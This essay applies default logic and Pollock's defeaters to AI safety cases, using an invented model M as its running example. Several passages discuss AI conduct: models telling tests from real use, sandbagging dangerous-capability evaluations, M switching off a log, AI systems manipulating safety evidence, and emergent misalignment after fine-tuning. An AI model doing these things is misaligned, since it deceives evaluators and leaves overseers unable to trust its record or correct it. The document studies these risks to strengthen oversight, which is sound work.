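# Defeasible reasoning in safety arguments about neural networks

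## Safety arguments that presume normal behaviour

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, and AI companies have recently begun to write them for their most capable models. These arguments usually depend on the presumption that a model will keep behaving well because it has behaved well whenever people observed it and nobody knows of a reason to doubt it. Philosophers call such an argument defeasible, meaning that it gives good reason to accept its conclusion but new information can undermine it. Researchers have built several formal systems for working out which defeasible arguments still hold after objections are considered. They built these systems for other purposes, and it is an open question whether the systems can support a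 safety case about a neural network.

### Claim, evidence, argument

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces how the practice spread to other industries, usually after a disaster. It reached offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and, most recently, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. A regulator who relies on safety cases sets a goal and lets the company decide how to meet it, on the grounds that the company knows its own technology best and that detailed rules would lag behind it. The company must then give the regulator an argument that it has met the goal.

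A safety case therefore contains a claim, evidence (test results, design records, measurements) and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is the easiest part to neglect. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a Risk Report claiming that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The report argued, roughly, that the model cannot easily do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, and that because AI research is an early indicator for other fields, automation is not close in those fields either.

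METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with the claim but rejected the survey offered as support for it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer the survey offered on the crucial question was a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous result would fit any probability from 0 to 50%. METR accepted the claim on other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. A reviewer who checked only whether the claim was true would have missed this fault in the survey.

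Safety cases have critics, and even Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that nobody has robust evidence that they work as a regulatory tool. They also concede that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

### Why the evidence is mostly behaviour

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made certain decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An engineer can point to a part, say what it is for, and show that it does that job. The developer of a neural network has much less to point to, because training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs score well, and no one specifies what each number is for. Developers therefore cannot check the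 network part by part, as they would check an engine.

A medical example from Habli and colleagues shows what developers do instead. One team used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to build a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sudden large changes in the dose of a vasopressor, one of the main drugs for sepsis, can significantly harm the patient. Nobody had programmed the system to make such changes, but when the team ran it on patient cases, it recommended them 35% of the time, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the team altered the training, the rate on the same cases fell to 8%.

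That team knew which hazard it was looking for and had a fixed task to test. Habli and colleagues call this kind of model purpose-specific, in contrast to general-purpose models, which developers build without a particular final system in mind. Nobody can list in advance all the situations in which a large language model must behave well, so any set of tests is a sample from an unknown range.

Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, the techniques for proving that software meets a specification, to be hard to apply to deep general-purpose networks, since engineers have long doubted their practicality even for simpler software. A proof would also need a precise definition of "behaves well". So the developer tests the model, fixes any serious problems it finds, and presumes that the model will behave in untested cases as it did in the tests.

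### Deductive and defeasible argument

In a deductive argument the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Nothing that anyone adds to the premises can take the conclusion away. Write Γ for a set of premises, and Γ ⊢ φ for "φ follows deductively from Γ". Then for any further premise ψ:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ.

Defeasible arguments lack what logicians call monotonicity, the property that adding premises never invalidates an inference. Suppose that a thermometer in a refrigerator reads 4 °C, and someone reasonably concludes that the refrigerator is at 4 °C. They then learn that the same thermometer also read 4 °C on a warm kitchen table. The original premise is still true, but it no longer supports the conclusion, even though the refrigerator may well be at 4 °C.

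Someone could make the argument deductive by adding the premise that this thermometer is always right. The news from the kitchen table would then contradict that premise, and the person would have to give it up. All the risk in a deductive argument lies in its premises, where a reader can see it, and one false premise makes the argument unsound. In a defeasible argument, new information can undermine the step from the premises to the conclusion even if the premises all remain true. Much of the dispute over safety cases for AI is about which kind of argument serves an overseer better.

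### The running example

The following five arguments concern a model called M. The model, the tests and the incident are all invented.

- **A.** M behaved well in 1,000 test tasks, so it will behave well in use.
- **B.** M can tell tests from real use, so the tests do not show this.
- **C.** M switched off a log in a real session, so it will not behave well.
- **D.** A software fault stopped the log, not M.
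- **E.** M behaved the same on tests made to look like real use, so B fails.

B and C weaken A in different ways. C is a reason to believe the opposite of A's conclusion. B undermines the link between the tests and the conclusion, as the kitchen table did for the thermometer, without giving any reason to think that M will behave badly. D undermines C in the same way, by removing the significance of the stopped log. E responds to B with evidence that, even if M can recognise ordinary tests, this ability doesn't change what M does. If M also recognised the disguised tests, E is much weaker than it seems.

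Suppose an overseer hears the arguments in this order and takes each at face value. After A, the overseer concludes that M will behave well. B removes the grounds for that conclusion, leaving no verdict. C then leads the overseer to conclude that M will behave badly, until D removes the grounds for that too. Finally, E defeats B, so no objection to A remains and the overseer returns to the first conclusion. The 1,000 test results stay the same throughout. Most people find each step reasonable, but it is fair to be uneasy about an approval that depends on both D and E holding up.

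Argument B, which has the most serious history, concerns test awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) lists the gaming of evaluations as its first threat. In its example, a model with very dangerous hacking abilities deliberately underperforms, and its evaluators classify it as a medium risk.

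### Frontier safety cases in late 2026

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, also write the safety arguments about them. Google DeepMind has published a case that its models cannot scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of that case. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Risk Report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its own experts draft the report, and its chief executive and a designated officer approve it. The policy requires outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed a high threshold for automating AI research and omits so much from its public version that a reader could not judge the conclusion. Anthropic describes such reviews as an experiment, for which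 there are "no well-established organizations or procedures". A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review, but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic held a general right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

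Public authorities have limited means of checking safety claims. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of these claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator, and companies give it access voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model (Ruberry 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). California's SB 53 goes further by letting government bodies verify companies' claims, though it leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues 2026) describes this approach as a first step. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

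Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that the existing safety case sketches for frontier AI leave out much of the method's substance. In one sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on test evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Their larger complaint is that the AI sketches mostly begin when the model is finished, whereas a traditional safety case begins with the design and stays in force until the system is retired. In their view, this leaves only a claim that the model is safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it.

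The complaint fits some sketches better than others. Balesni and colleagues intend their arguments to apply throughout a model's life, and acknowledge that many of the assumptions behind them have yet to be met. A fuller record of design decisions would also help less than it does in aerospace. One decision that Feakins and colleagues cite is a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, presented as cutting the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but those percentages come from observing models in tests. The York group is right that developers should justify how they interpret test results, but even with that justification, the safety case would still rest on a presumption about behaviour.

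### Six demands of oversight

An elegant formal system may still be the wrong tool for deciding whether a company may release a model. The six requirements below are this report's own criteria for judging whether a system suits that decision. No regulator has issued them in this form.

1. *Doubt blocks approval.* If the arguments for and against safety leave the matter unsettled, the model does not get approval. A wrong refusal costs a company time and money. A wrong approval may be impossible to reverse, most plainly when the company has published the model for anyone to download.

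2. *Contradictions stay local.* A large case draws on the work of many teams, and some of their findings will conflict. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement whatever, "M is safe" included. A quarrel over one log should not prove the whole case, and it should not wipe out unrelated findings about, say, biological weapons.

3. *Concealment earns nothing.* A rule that presumes good behaviour until someone finds evidence against it rewards whoever keeps the evidence out of sight. That could be a company or the model itself. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessment, analysts consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence.

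4. *Remaining risk is stated.* Developers cannot remove every hazard, so somebody has to decide whether to accept what is left. Feakins and colleagues call this person the risk owner. Nobody can responsibly accept a risk of unstated size, and a survey that cannot distinguish 1% from 49% does not state one.

5. *People can check the case in time.* Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce safety cases that look coherent with no human understanding behind them. Careful checking is slow. METR began its official review on 6 March and delivered it on 27 April, more than seven weeks later, and that was for one section of one report.

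6. *Approval lapses when the model changes.* Further training can alter the very behaviour that the tests recorded. METR confined its conclusion to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and noted that it did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promises a fresh analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The demand here is stricter: after any change, the old approval counts for nothing until someone shows that it carries over.

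The first demand is easy to meet badly, because anybody can raise a doubt. A system that approved nothing would meet it perfectly, so meeting it is useful only if the system also approves sound cases.

### Five views

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter's default logic turns the presumption of good behaviour into an explicit rule, which allows its conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts a stated condition. The philosopher John Pollock's theory of defeaters distinguishes objections to a conclusion, like C, from objections to the link between evidence and conclusion, like B. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation ignores the content of arguments and uses a record of which ones attack which to calculate the sets that can be accepted together. Defenders of deductive arguments want every inference in the finished case to be deductively valid. They would move the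 doubts into the premises and investigate them until no credible new information would change the decision. Defenders of probabilities would have the overseer estimate how likely M is to cause harm and revise that estimate with each new piece of evidence.

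## The case for default logic

Reiter published default logic in 1980 as a way to reason with facts that hold typically but not always. Most people who are told that Polly is a bird assume that she flies, and they drop the assumption if they learn that she is a penguin. In Argument A, the overseer likewise assumes that M will behave well in use until there is evidence that it won't.

### Defaults and extensions

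A default rule has three parts. The prerequisite is something the reasoner must already believe. The justification is something that must be consistent with the reasoner's beliefs, though nobody has to show that it is true. The conclusion is what the reasoner may then add. Logicians write the parts in the order *prerequisite : justification / conclusion*, so argument A becomes

Passed : Good / Good

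where Passed means "M behaved well in 1,000 test tasks" and Good means "M will behave well in use". In words: if M passed its tests, and nothing the overseer believes rules out good behaviour, conclude that M will behave well.

A default theory combines such rules with a list of facts. It is hard to work out what follows from one, because whether a rule applies depends on the overseer's other beliefs, some of which come from other rules. Reiter's solution was to guess the complete set of beliefs and then test the guess. The test builds a new set, starting from the facts alone. It adds whatever follows deductively, along with the conclusion of any default whose prerequisite is already in the new set and whose justification is consistent with the guess, and continues until there is nothing left to add. If the result is exactly the guessed set, that set is an extension. An extension is a fixed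 point of this procedure, meaning that the procedure returns the same set it was given.

With Passed as the only fact and A as the only rule, three guesses are worth trying (each set also includes its deductive consequences).

| Guess | Outcome | Extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, Good | Passed, Good | Yes |
| Passed | Passed, Good | No, the guess omits a conclusion that rule A licenses |
| Passed, not Good | Passed | No, nothing supports "not Good" |

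This theory has one extension, which contains Good. Some theories have several extensions because their rules support contradictory conclusions, and others have none.

*A tutorial on default reasoning* (Antoniou, 1998) gives an equivalent check that needs no guess. The reasoner applies defaults one at a time and keeps two lists. The first holds everything concluded so far, and the second holds the negation of every justification used, which must never be concluded. If no statement is on both lists and no further default applies, the first list is an extension.

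### Withdrawing the conclusion

The rule above cannot register argument B. The discovery that M can tell tests from real use does not contradict Good, so the rule still applies. The author has to write the worry into the justification:

Passed : Good and not Aware / Good

As long as the overseer knows nothing about test awareness, Good still follows. Once Aware is added to the facts, it contradicts the rule's justification, so the rule no longer applies. The only extension then contains Passed and Aware, but neither Good nor its negation. This is right, because B gives no reason to think that M will behave badly. An overseer who approves M only when Good follows would refuse approval, as the first demand of oversight requires.

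Arguments C and D fit the same pattern. C becomes a default rule for inferring "not Good" from the stopped log, with "no software fault" in its justification. D supplies the fact that blocks that inference.

Argument E takes more work. If the fact Aware blocks rule A directly, no later fact can unblock it. The author has to spell out why test awareness matters, which is that it may make the tests unrepresentative of real use. That gives a new version of rule A and a separate rule B:

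A. Passed : Good and Representative / Good

B. Aware : not Representative and not SameWhenDisguised / not Representative

When the overseer learns that M is test-aware, rule B yields "not Representative", which disables rule A. If the overseer then learns that M behaved the same on disguised tests, rule B no longer applies and the overseer can conclude Good again. This version is also easier to maintain, because a team that finds another fault in the tests can add a rule concluding "not Representative" without changing rule A.

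### Why an overseer might want it

The main attraction of default logic is that it lets people use a rule without first ruling out every exception. Antoniou's example is a commuter who usually takes the bus. A deductive rule would have to list every possible obstacle, such as a strike or icy roads. The commuter would have to check each one every morning and might arrive hours late. With a default, the commuter sets out and changes plan on seeing a strike notice at the stop. The developer of a general-purpose model has no exhaustive list of exceptions, and Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, observes that the rules people reason with do not always come with one.

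The benefit is smaller for objections like B. Any fact that contradicts Good blocks rule A, even if nobody foresaw it, but a fact that only weakens the link between tests and use doesn't block the rule until someone connects it to the justification. The version with Representative lets people make that connection after they discover the fact, though someone still has to notice that it is needed.

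Defaults also make presumptions explicit. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic inferred that automation was not close in other fields because it was not close in AI research. Written as a default, that step would need a justification, such as "no other important field is easier to automate than AI research". A reviewer could then look for a counterexample.

Law offers some evidence that people can work with rules in this form. Statutes often state a general rule and scatter the exceptions over several articles. For example, a household might pay income tax at 20% unless it is large or has a low income. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language that lets lawyers write code in the same pattern, using a version of default logic with priorities between rules. *CUTECat* (2024) adds a tool for testing such code. But a statute is an easier subject than a neural network, because legislators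 have already written down the exceptions.

Software can also compute extensions. In *dl2asp*, Chen, Wan and colleagues translate default theories into answer set programming, a form of logic programming with efficient solvers, and apply their system to a fair division problem. The translation covers propositional theories, whose basic statements have no internal structure. The rules about M are propositional. Large theories can take a lot of computation.

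Default logic does not show how large the remaining risk is. In *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, Reiter and Criscuolo (1980) distinguish two meanings of "most". "Most voters prefer Carter" reports a majority, and nobody would infer from it that a particular voter, Maureen, prefers Carter. "Most birds fly" describes a normal bird, and it supports the assumption that a particular bird, Polly, flies. Default logic deals only with claims about what is normal. Anyone who writes rule A is therefore claiming that good behaviour is normal for M, which is more than a count of successes can establish. The rule would also work identically if M had passed ten tests instead of 1,000. An overseer who must accept a stated risk would need to get the figure elsewhere.

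### Theories with no extension

The shortest theory without an extension has no facts and a single default, under which the reasoner concludes not-p if p is consistent with what it believes. If the reasoner does not believe not-p, then p is consistent with its beliefs, so the rule applies and it has to believe not-p after all. If it does believe not-p, the rule does not apply and nothing else supports the belief, so neither case gives an extension.

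Two teams could produce that rule between them without intending to. A safety team might write, "As long as nothing suggests that M is running unmonitored, presume that M poses no threat." To save money, the operations team might have a policy of running models unmonitored if they pose no threat. Each rule looks sensible alone. But if M is presumed to pose no threat, the operations policy implies that it runs unmonitored, which removes the basis for the presumption. Without the presumption, nothing suggests that M is unmonitored, so the safety team's rule applies again.

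An extension has to cover the whole theory, so a safety case containing this loop yields no verdict on biological weapons either, even though the loop is about monitoring. This violates the requirement that contradictions stay local. Careless software may also report that "M is safe". A cautious reasoner accepts only the statements that appear in every extension, and if there are no extensions, every statement passes that test trivially. A reviewer therefore has to confirm that an extension exists before relying on the software's output.

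Antoniou describes two attitudes to the problem. One is that the author wrote nonsense and the logic is not to blame, just as a programming language is not to blame for a bug in a program. The other is that a logic should tolerate faults, since information now comes from many sources, and pieces that make sense separately can cause problems when combined. The second attitude suits safety cases better because many teams contribute to them. Lukaszewicz's justified default logic and Schaub's constrained default logic are variants of Reiter's system that tolerate such faults. In both, a default is not applied if doing so would invalidate its own justification or one already in use, and every theory has at least one extension of a modified kind. In the monitoring example, either variant would leave "M poses no threat" unproved and keep the rest of the case intact.

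### Normal and semi-normal defaults

Reiter also guaranteed an extension by restricting the form of the rules. In a normal default, the justification is the same as the conclusion, as in "Passed : Good / Good". Reiter proved that a theory always has an extension if all its defaults are normal. A semi-normal default adds a further condition to the justification, as in "Good and not Aware", and a theory with such defaults may have no extension.

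Reiter at first claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are normal. Reiter and Criscuolo withdrew the claim the same year, after finding that normal defaults can give absurd results in combination. For example, high school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. Together, these rules imply by default that a given dropout has a job, although neither rule was meant to support that conclusion. A safety case could go wrong in the same way. Models trained on the test tasks typically pass the tests, and models that pass the tests typically behave well. Together, these rules make training on the test tasks a reason to trust a model. The fix is a semi-normal default whose justification includes "not trained on the test tasks".

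Semi-normal theories also lack semi-monotonicity, a property of normal theories. When someone adds new normal defaults to a normal theory, every old extension is contained in some new one. Reiter and Criscuolo count this as an advantage of normal theories, since people can keep their old beliefs when new rules arrive. Its value for oversight is doubtful, because if one extension of a normal theory contains Good, no objection in the form of another normal rule can remove Good from every extension. A developer who needed only one favourable extension could keep claiming support for M however many such objections critics added. With semi-normal rules like A, an objection can remove the conclusion from every extension.

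Default logic requires more checking, however. Reiter and Criscuolo warn that a new default can be correct by itself and still lead to unwarranted conclusions when combined with the others. They propose software that searches for pairs of rules with opposite conclusions. For each pair, it would first try to prove that no case can fall under both rules. If it couldn't, it would prompt the designer to say which conclusion, if either, should hold where the rules overlap. A safety case built from defaults would need a similar check with every addition, and people would have to answer the questions it raised.

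### Specificity and priorities

Penguins are birds, so the rules "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" both apply to a penguin. People prefer the penguin rule because it is more specific, but Reiter's system has no such preference built in. If both rules are normal defaults, it gives one extension in which the penguin flies and another in which it does not. Whoever writes the rules has to remove the unwanted extension by hand with a semi-normal rule, or use a later version of the logic that ranks defaults. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) gives a formal account of what makes one default explanation more specific than another.

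The same pattern occurs with AI models. Assistant models typically refuse to write attack code, but those that a developer has tuned for security testing typically agree to. Tuned assistants are a subset of assistants, so the rule about them is more specific and should take precedence.

Specificity does not settle the conflict between A and C, however. Some models pass their tests and never stop a log, and others stop a log without having passed any tests, so neither rule covers a subclass of the models covered by the other. Antoniou lists other grounds for ranking rules, including authority, recency and the reliability of the source. An overseer could also rank warnings above reassurances. C would then prevail over A until D disabled it, which is the cautious order. But somebody has to choose the ranking, and a company that ranks its own rules could put the reassuring ones on top, although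 a reviewer would be able to see that it had done so.

Brewka's version of default logic allows rules about how defaults are ranked, so priorities can depend on circumstances. As a result, some theories again have no extension, even if every default is normal. In Antoniou's example, two defaults each give priority to the other. Two audit teams would be in the same position if each team's procedures required it to defer to the other.

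### The drowning problem and emergent misalignment

Several related systems build in specificity by ranking rules according to how exceptional the cases they cover are. *Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics* (2013) gives an example using a ranking procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The procedure puts "birds fly" and "birds have wings" on the ordinary level, and "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" on the level for exceptions. For a penguin, the two levels conflict, so the reasoner discards the whole ordinary level and can no longer conclude that the penguin has wings. Logicians call this the drowning problem, in which an object that is abnormal in one respect loses every other presumption too.

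Default logic does not have this problem because it checks each default separately, and nothing contradicts the default that birds have wings when it is applied to penguins. One repair for other systems is lexicographic closure, which *Reasoning about exceptions in ontologies* (2018) describes. It lets a subclass keep as many of the usual properties as it consistently can, but working out which ones may mean comparing exponentially many combinations.

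One argument for drowning, which *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* considers, is that penguins are known to be unusual birds, so it may be prudent not to assume they have any of the normal properties of birds. The paper replies that drowning still blocks too many inferences, because a yellow penguin would also lose the typical properties of yellow things, although it is not known to be an unusual yellow thing.

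Experiments on neural networks give the prudent argument some support. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow task makes its behaviour worsen broadly. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause misalignment on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same effect in Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the mean alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

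Suppose an overseer knew only that this model had learned to give reckless financial advice. If each kind of conduct had its own default, the overseer would have dropped the presumption about finance and kept the others. A system with the drowning problem would have dropped them all, which on this evidence would have been the better response. The example of birds' wings and flight is a poor guide here because a penguin's inability to fly does not affect its wings, whereas fine-tuning for one task changes a network that also performs all the others.

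However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varies across test questions. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activations on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning, so developers may eventually be able to forecast which presumptions will fail. The Llama experiment also suggests that a model can have one good trait and lack others. When the researchers used two methods to push the misaligned model's internal activity towards honesty, its honesty scores rose to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above where they had started, but 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned.

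Wholesale drowning, in which any oddity cancels every presumption about a model, would also make approval impossible, because every model is odd in some way. Overusing semicolons would be enough to disqualify a model. The experiments involved fine-tuning on harmful data and are not evidence that harmless quirks spread in the same way.

Default logic can express something in between. The author can add a shared condition, Intact, to the justifications of all the presumptions about M's conduct. Intact means that training has not damaged M's conduct in general. Another rule lets the author infer "not Intact" from evidence that M's training data included harmful examples. One such finding would then cancel the presumptions about honesty, medical advice and code together. Claims that do not depend on M's good conduct, such as the claim that M has no access to the company's payment system, would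 stand. Default logic does not determine which presumptions should share the condition, and experiments on emergent misalignment have so far given only a rough idea of how far the damage spreads.

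## The case for Pollock's defeaters

The writer of a default rule has to work out what might block it, and the logic provides no method for doing so. Pollock, who worked on defeasible reasoning for some forty years, began with everyday inferences from perception, memory, samples and statistics. He asked what would make a sensible person give each one up, and concluded that new information can do this in only two ways. It can be a reason to think the conclusion is false, or a reason to think the evidence does not bear on the conclusion.

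### Red objects and red lights

In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) calls a reason conclusive if it logically entails its conclusion. He calls other good reasons prima facie, meaning that they are defeasible. If an object looks red to someone, that is a prima facie reason for them to believe it is red.

Suppose a friend who saw the object in daylight says it is white. The friend might be mistaken, but the report is still a reason to deny that the object is red, so it is a rebutting defeater. Suppose instead that the viewer learns that red lamps are shining on the object and that red light can make white things look red. The viewer can no longer reasonably infer from the object's appearance that it is red. But the lamps are not evidence that it is another colour, because red objects also look red in red light. The information about the lamps is an undercutting defeater, because it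 is a reason to doubt that looking red indicates being red in this case.

Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, gives exact definitions. If P is a defeasible reason for Q, then

- a rebutting defeater is any reason to believe not-Q;
- an undercutting defeater is any reason to believe P ⊗ Q.

P ⊗ Q means "P does not guarantee Q" or, more precisely, that P might be true even if Q were false. In argument A, P is M's record of good behaviour in 1,000 test tasks and Q is its good behaviour in use. An undercutting defeater is therefore any reason to think M might have produced that record even if it were going to behave badly in use.

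The second definition is needed because the lamps are not even slight evidence that the object is not red. If they were, they would also weaken an argument from a label reading "red" on the object's box, and they don't. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock draws arguments as diagrams in which the arrow from a rebutting defeater points at the conclusion, because the defeater counts against every defeasible argument for it, while the arrow from an undercutting defeater points at a single inference. Rebuttal also works in both directions, since a reason for Q is a reason against not-Q, but undercutting does not, because the object's red appearance is no reason to doubt what anyone says about the lamps.

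Argument C, that M switched off a log, is a rebutting defeater. It counts against the 1,000 tests and equally against any other evidence of good behaviour, such as a study of M's training data. The tests also count against C. If the two sides are equally strong, Pollock advises believing neither, so the overseer has no grounds for approval. Argument B, that M can tell tests from real use, is an undercutting defeater. It removes the support that the tests gave but does not weaken the study of the training data. The developer can therefore answer B with a different kind of evidence, but answering C requires explaining why the log was switched off or presenting stronger evidence of good behaviour.

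Philosophers accept the distinction between undercutting and rebutting defeaters more readily than Pollock's explanation of it. In *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, Sturgeon describes a pollster who asks 1,000 Texans how they will vote, finds that 87% say Republican, and infers that roughly 87% of Texans will vote that way. The pollster then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. On a simplified version of Pollock's view, this news undercuts the poll because it is a reason to believe that Texans' voting intentions did not produce the answers. Sturgeon objects that this belief is consistent with 87% of Texans voting Republican, so it is puzzling that holding it should destroy the poll's support for that conclusion. Rebuttal raises no such puzzle, since nobody can rationally believe both a claim and its negation. The objection is a good one, but it concerns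 why undercutting works, and the pollster should discard the poll whether or not Pollock's explanation is right.

Pollock points out that his prima facie reasons closely resemble default rules. A reason P for Q with defeaters R₁ to Rₙ corresponds to the default "P : not-R₁, …, not-Rₙ / Q". Prakken and Horty explain in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* that people usually write defaults about a particular subject, such as birds, whereas Pollock's reasons are general patterns of inference that each come with their own defeaters. A developer who follows Pollock therefore cannot simply assert the rule that models which pass these tests behave well. The developer has to present argument A as reasoning from a sample, which opens it to the objections that apply to any sample.

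### From most tasks to this task

The pattern that matters most for tests is the statistical syllogism, which leads from "most F are G" to "this F is G". Pollock states it with a probability. Write prob(G/F) for the probability that something is G, given that it is F. Then, for any r above 0.5:

"c is F, and prob(G/F) ≥ r" is a defeasible reason to believe "c is G".

The reason is stronger when r is higher. It also has an undercutting defeater of its own:

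"c is also H, and prob(G/F and H) ≠ prob(G/F)".

If nine out of ten birds fly and Tweety is a bird, there is reason to think that Tweety flies. If Tweety is also a penguin, and a different proportion of penguins fly, the figure for birds no longer supports that conclusion, and the figure for penguins supports the opposite one. Pollock calls this a subproperty defeater. In default logic, someone has to rewrite or rank the rules to get this result, but Pollock gets it from the statistical syllogism itself. He argues that every convincing example of a specific rule overriding a general one involves a few kinds of reasoning, including the statistical syllogism, that require using all the relevant information one has.

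Argument A applies this pattern in two steps. It first infers from the 1,000 tests that M behaves well on, say, at least 99% of tasks, and then infers that M will behave well on the next task. Now suppose that customers start giving M overnight jobs, which the tests never included, and that M behaves well on 45 of the first 50. For the next overnight job, this record defeats the 99% figure, and the relevant figure is 90%. That is still above 0.5, so the syllogism still supports the belief that M will behave well on this job. But an overseer is unlikely to approve a model that misbehaves on one overnight job in ten. Pollock separates the question of what to do from the question of what to believe, so a belief that the syllogism supports is not by itself a reason to release M.

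The syllogism also doesn't support predicting that M will succeed at every task, even though it supports predicting success at each one. At a failure rate of 1%, M will fail about 100 times in 10,000 tasks. Combining the individual predictions would be like concluding that every ticket in a lottery will lose because each one probably will. "M will behave well in use" is a claim about the whole run, so the syllogism alone cannot establish it.

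The subproperty defeater requires some reason to believe that the two rates differ. Before anyone had counted the overnight jobs, an overseer would have known only that such jobs were unlike the tests. Under Pollock's formula, the overseer could then still rely on the 99% figure, unless they had some other reason to think the tests were a poor guide. This puts the burden of proof on the person who doubts the model, and it gives developers a reason not to collect figures on the narrower class. Pollock's theory doesn't include a presumption that the rates differ under new conditions until the developer shows that they don't, but it allows a cautious overseer to add one.

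### Sorting the doubts about tests

The usual doubts about behavioural tests concern two arguments. One is A. The other is that M failed to carry out a dangerous task when testers asked it to, so it lacks the ability. Pollock's definitions apply to these arguments as follows.

| Doubt | What it leaves standing | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated data: M met the test tasks in training | M passed, perhaps from memory | Undercutting |
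| Wrong version: testers used an earlier M | Nothing about the present M | Doubt about the premise |
| Changed inputs: users set tasks unlike the tests | M passed, on other tasks | Undercutting |
| Weak elicitation: testers did not draw out M's full ability | M failed, perhaps for want of better prompts or tools | Undercutting |
| Holding back: M may have failed on purpose | M failed, perhaps by choice | Undercutting; proof of it can also rebut |

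Four of the five doubts are at least partly undercutting, which is a strong argument for a theory that treats undercutting defeaters as a separate kind. An overseer who looked only for evidence of bad behaviour would miss most of what can go wrong with a test. More information can, however, turn an undercutting doubt into a rebutting one. Weak elicitation undercuts the claim that M lacks a dangerous ability, but if a second team with better tools gets M to perform the task, that rebuts the claim.

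The mere possibility that M is holding back undercuts the inference from its failure to its inability. Proof that M failed deliberately would suggest that it was hiding an ability, which rebuts the claim of inability. It would also show that M deceived its evaluators, which rebuts the conclusion of A. The developer cannot answer these rebuttals just by rerunning the ability test more carefully.

The wrong-version case fits neither of Pollock's two kinds of defeater neatly. According to Prakken and Horty, Pollock left attacks on premises out of his system because he wanted to know what follows defeasibly from a consistent body of information. One way to fit the case in is to treat the overseer's belief that M behaved well as an inference from a test report. The news that the report describes an earlier version then undercuts that inference. The other way is to add a third kind of defeat, as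 Prakken does in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, where he calls it undermining.

With three kinds of defeater, how a doubt is classified depends on how the author words the argument. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) classes "tests missed important conditions" as undercutting. He classes a doubt about whether the tests were a random selection from normal operation as undermining, because it disputes a stated fact about the evidence. A developer could move much the same doubt from undercutting to undermining by adding the words "representative of real use" to the premise. This does not harm the overseer as long as somebody deals with the doubt, whichever class it falls in.

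### Confidence by eliminating doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built a method of assessing safety cases on this classification. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) combines the classification with Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a claim should grow as people identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it. The three engineers later named the method eliminative argumentation. Their standard example is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, that rebuts the claim. If both his parents were foreigners not settled in Bermuda, that undercuts the inference, though Harry may have become British in some other way. If he was born in London, that undermines the premise.

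Their rebutting defeater is stricter than Pollock's, because it must prove the claim false. Pollock's version suits AI better, because an incident like the stopped log seldom proves a claim false by itself, but an overseer still needs to count it against the claim.

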